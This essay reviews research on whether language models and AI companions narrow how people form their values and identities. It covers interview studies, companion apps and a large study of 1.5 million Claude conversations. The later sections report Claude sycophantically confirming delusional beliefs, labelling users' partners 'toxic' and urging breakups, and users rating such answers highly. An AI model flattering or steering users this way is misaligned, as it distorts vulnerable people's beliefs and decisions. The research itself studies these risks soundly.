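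Many earlier influences reached large audiences or gave personal advice, but far fewer did both. A newspaper reaches a whole country without addressing anyone in particular, while a friend advises one person from the experience of one life. A popular language model advises hundreds of millions of people about their own circumstances, and its advice to them shares many defaults.

Even this combination has a precedent in the Catholic Church, which for centuries has given personal advice on a very large scale through confessors who studied the same doctrine. The differences from a chatbot mostly favour the confessor. The doctrine has a name and a published text, so a penitent knows whose view she is hearing. Confessors also vary, and people soon learn which ones are lenient. However, a confessor may belong to the community whose judgement she fears, and he isn't available in the middle of the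 night if she wants advice about whether to leave it.

Farrell and colleagues note that markets and bureaucracies provoked the same dispute about homogenisation. Max Weber feared that they would make life deadeningly uniform, while John Stuart Mill thought that trade would expose people to other ways of living. Such cases do not show that societies adapt on their own, because people had to work to establish editors, peer review and libel laws for print, and to revise these institutions constantly.

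### Models as a means of self-formation

Vallor compares AI to a mirror that shows people their past and tempts them to take it for their future. Story (2024) replies in *Review of The AI Mirror* that the comparison also gives a reason to value AI. People have always made things that reflect them, including rituals, oral traditions, historical novels and memoirs, and each reveals something that the others miss. A memoir, for example, shows what events felt like, which a chronicle leaves out. Story adds that people need such reflections to choose freely, because someone who does not understand her past will go on reacting to it. Story therefore thinks Vallor spends too little time on what AI might be especially good at showing.

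Language models may help people see how others usually talk. A memoir presents one family from the inside, but a chatbot can produce twenty descriptions of "a family" in a minute, and the woman with the nephew could count how many include a husband. The count would measure the model, not society, since filtering and preference training also affect the result. Still, it would give her something specific to point to, where before she had only a vague sense of being left out. It might also help the married mother next door notice that families are assumed to include a husband.

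This use is demanding because the user has to suspect that there is a pattern, think to ask repeatedly, and then treat the answers as evidence of that pattern rather than as advice. Sociology students might do this in a seminar, but someone on a deadline to write a paragraph for a school newsletter probably won't.

Story is also more optimistic than Vallor about people's ability to avoid misusing AI. Early in the history of photography, many people misjudged what a photograph could prove. Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, believed that photographs of two girls with fairies at Cottingley were real. People now know better, and Story expects them to adjust to language models in a similar way. This seems likely for the mistake Story has in mind, taking a chatbot for a person, but less likely for a model's default assumptions about family life. People learned to doubt photographs because some turned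 out to be fakes, but no event reveals that a model's picture of the normal household is only one among many. Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues also found that warning writers about slanted software did not protect them from its influence.

The essay in Law & Liberty makes a different case for models. Heidegger called speech "idle talk" when it passes on what people say without anyone thinking it through. Much of this talk is necessary, including summaries of long reports and round-ups of the news. If machines took over this work, people would have more time for conversation and thought of their own. The essay offers this only as a possibility, and cites Hannah Arendt's warning that a society of labourers freed from labour may no longer know of any higher activity that would make the freedom worth having.

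It can be hard to tell in advance which talk is idle. A bus driver would lose little if a chatbot filled in his incident forms. A letter of condolence is also formulaic, but many people discover what a dead colleague meant to them while searching for something to say to his widow. If a chatbot writes the letter, the widow may notice no difference, but the sender will have missed a chance to think about his own life.

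The same essay suggests that models could make people more aware of the decisions they can't hand over. A chatbot can explain what follows from a moral theory, or which norms a society applies to divorce, but a woman remains responsible for deciding which of these theories or norms should govern her marriage. Finding that the chatbot can't take over this responsibility might remind her that the decision is hers. A chatbot that tells her what to do gives her no such reminder, however, and many users seem content to be told.

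Farrell and colleagues also see a use for models that represent different perspectives and debate one another, since their disagreements might reveal gaps in what people know. In response to the teenager's question, such models could argue about work as a monk, a shop steward and a surgeon. Depending on the models' training data, the three could offer different outlooks or express the same one in different words.

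### Gains and costs for different people

Fischer and de Boer concede that models might help some people challenge the status quo by exposing it. But they argue that this does not excuse the harm, because models damage the self-formation of many others, especially people society already marginalises.

There is a statistical reason to take the reply seriously. As the Knight First Amendment Institute essay explains, training a model to do well on average means accepting worse results in rare situations to get better ones in common situations. The model may give no sign that it is handling a case badly. A man with an ordinary problem in an ordinary marriage therefore benefits from a vast amount of experience, while someone in an unusual household is more likely to get advice that suits other people, delivered just as confidently.

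But marginalised people may also gain the most. Suppose a gay boy lives in a strict religious village where he cannot safely ask anyone about his feelings. A chatbot may be the first to treat his question as ordinary. The prevailing view in its training data may be much more accepting of him than the prevailing view in his village, so a view that is dominant on the web can be an alternative where he lives. However, the same chatbot may have assumed he was straight at the start of the conversation and asked whether he has a girlfriend.

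A language model can therefore both harm and help the same person, and the balance probably depends on who else he can talk to. A gay man in a large city has friends, books and organisations that describe his life better than a chatbot does, so for him the careless question is mostly a nuisance. Whether models constrain the self more than other influences do varies from person to person, because people differ so much in the other influences available to them.

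### What users report about themselves

Kvietkute and Ness (2025), in *Encountering Generative AI*, interviewed 16 people aged 20 to 25 in Norway about how they use ChatGPT to reflect on their lives. They recruited through posters on a university campus and accepted only people who regularly used ChatGPT for reflective or emotional purposes. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes.

Some participants had asked ChatGPT to interpret them. One pasted in a 5,000-word autobiography and asked whether the patterns in it made sense. Another asked why they always fell for unavailable partners. People ask such questions when they try to turn separate events into a life story, which the philosopher Paul Ricœur considered central to having a self.

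The answers impressed participants less than one might expect. One said that ChatGPT "always tries to find links, even when they might not be there". Another thought it offered nothing truly new but helped them see things differently. Participants valued an interpretation because it made them think, whether or not it was true, much as people may learn something from a horoscope they don't believe. One described the chatbot as a mixture of diary and therapist, which is close to the friendlier use of a notebook that Foucault found in antiquity.

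Kvietkute and Ness distinguish between consulting a chatbot, which means asking for arguments and then judging them, and outsourcing a decision to it, which means letting its recommendation replace one's own reasoning. One participant who consulted it said, "I ask it to lay out the arguments, but I still decide." Another admitted to sometimes just following ChatGPT's suggestion because that was easier than thinking everything through. Most participants fell between the two, and they used the same chatbot for decisions about holidays, degree courses and voting. On politics, they often asked for summaries of party platforms rather than a recommendation.

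The interviews also provide some evidence that chatbots take the place of other people. Participants described turning to ChatGPT "instead of asking a friend", mainly over small decisions, because it was easier than bothering someone. One participant used it to soften messages after hearing that their tone could be too strict. This probably spares recipients some irritation, but it also means that fewer of them will tell the sender that a message sounded harsh, which is how the sender learned of the problem.

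Interviews like these can show what kinds of use exist and how people make sense of them. They can't show how common each kind is, particularly when the researchers selected people who already used ChatGPT for reflection. They also can't show whether using it changed who anyone is, because a participant who has gradually stopped deliberating may sincerely report that she still decides for herself.

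Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, are a more intense case. Leuenberger observes in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* that people learn who they are from others' reactions. Someone whose jokes make people laugh comes to think of herself as funny. A companion that never judges can help a user talk about shameful experiences and try out sides of himself that he would hide from other people.

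The same agreeableness can mislead him. If he is cruel to a companion, it is unlikely to respond with the anger or withdrawal that would show him he had gone too far. It also has only the information he gives it, so it can't compare his account of a quarrel with anyone else's. Leuenberger adds that the relationship belongs to a company. Replika, one of the best-known companion apps, passed 40 million users in 2025. Some users described earlier changes to their companions' personalities as heartbreaking. Human friends change and leave too, but they have usually put something of their own into the friendship.

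Leuenberger derives these effects from how companies design companions, not from data about users, and expects them to vary from person to person. One proposed remedy is a setting for how agreeable a companion is, but the people who most need a less agreeable companion may be the least likely to choose one.

Schiller and colleagues also make a conceptual argument, about assistants that predict what a user wants and act on it. They worry about an "essentialist self 2.0", in which an assistant that keeps acting on a person's learned preferences may make it harder for her to discover that she wants something else. For example, a man whose assistant has booked steakhouses for two years might take longer to notice that he would like to give up meat. The opposite danger is an assistant that aims to hold a user's attention and keeps testing new ways to arouse his desires. Advertisers have long tried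 to do this, but they could not write a new appeal to each person every few minutes.

People also hold one another to outdated impressions. A family may still treat a careful woman of forty as clumsy because she broke a vase when she was nine. She can correct an assistant's profile of her in a sentence, while her brothers may never stop joking about the vase. Their jokes are obvious to her, but she may not notice that a profile is shaping the assistant's suggestions, and only then is the assistant the greater risk.

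### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

The largest study of these questions is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions. They analysed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025 to find out how often a conversation could "disempower" its user. They define a user as disempowered if her beliefs about reality become inaccurate, or if her value judgements or actions depart from her own values.

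A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For values, they rated how far the user handed moral judgement to the model. Occasionally asking for the model's opinion counted as mild, and regularly asking it to decide right and wrong counted as moderate. Systematically outsourcing moral judgement, with remarks such as "I only trust your ethical guidance", counted as severe. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest. In a test, more than 95 percent of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

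Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality was rare, appearing in 76 of every 100,000 conversations. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than 10 of every 100,000. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 76 in 100,000 would affect about 76,000 people daily. Rates also varied widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software, which made up about 40 percent of all use.

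Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 48 of every 100,000 conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 18 they had acted in a way they appeared to regret. Some sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". Schiller and colleagues asked whether people could fully own actions that an assistant planned for them, and these users felt that they could not.

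The researchers found no case in which a user's value judgements had demonstrably departed from her values, but they could detect such a case only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation. They would miss someone who adopts a chatbot's verdict on her marriage and is happy with it.

The definition also fits self-formation imperfectly, because it compares a person's judgements with values she already has, which the researchers think each person must discover for herself. The teenager is still forming the values they would measure him against. The definition would count the married mother who receives the standard picture of a family as fully empowered, because the picture is accurate for her and agrees with her values, whereas Fischer and de Boer would say she has stopped growing.

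Sycophancy was the most common way a distorted view of reality arose. Users suspected that others were persecuting them, or believed that they had a divine mission, and Claude confirmed these beliefs. Such beliefs are very far from the dominant discourse, so the findings do not, on the whole, show models imposing prevailing views.

In conversations about values, by contrast, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner loved them, and Claude sometimes called the partner "toxic", "narcissistic" or "gaslighting" and told the user to leave. Many people now use these terms from popular psychology to judge relationships. A woman who tells Claude a complicated story about one man may come to see him as an example of a type. That is closer to what Fischer and de Boer fear, although her best friend may well use the same words.

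Nearly all the users who received such verdicts had asked for them, and few pushed back. Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as harmful in itself, since children defer to parents and patients to doctors. But users' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether deferring served them well. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher than average share of thumbs-up ratings. So did conversations in which users had apparently come to believe something false. The share was below average only when people had acted on the model's words or judgement in ways they seemed to regret.

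In these rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though it stayed below 10 percent. The researchers can't say why, but models may have changed, people may have grown more willing to confide in them, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The researchers also tested whether a program that Anthropic uses to score answers in training would reward disempowering ones. On 360 artificial conversations, picking the answers it scored highest did little to change how often disempowering answers appeared.

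None of these figures has a human baseline. People also flatter their friends, diagnose one another's boyfriends and tell one another what to text, but nobody has rated a million of those conversations on the same scale. The study covers only one company's chatbot, and it treats each conversation separately, so it cannot track a person over time. The Norwegian interviews record what people said on a single occasion. To find out whether models constrain people more than other influences do, researchers would have to follow the same people for years, recording whom else they ask for advice and whether they ask those people less often as they use chatbots more.
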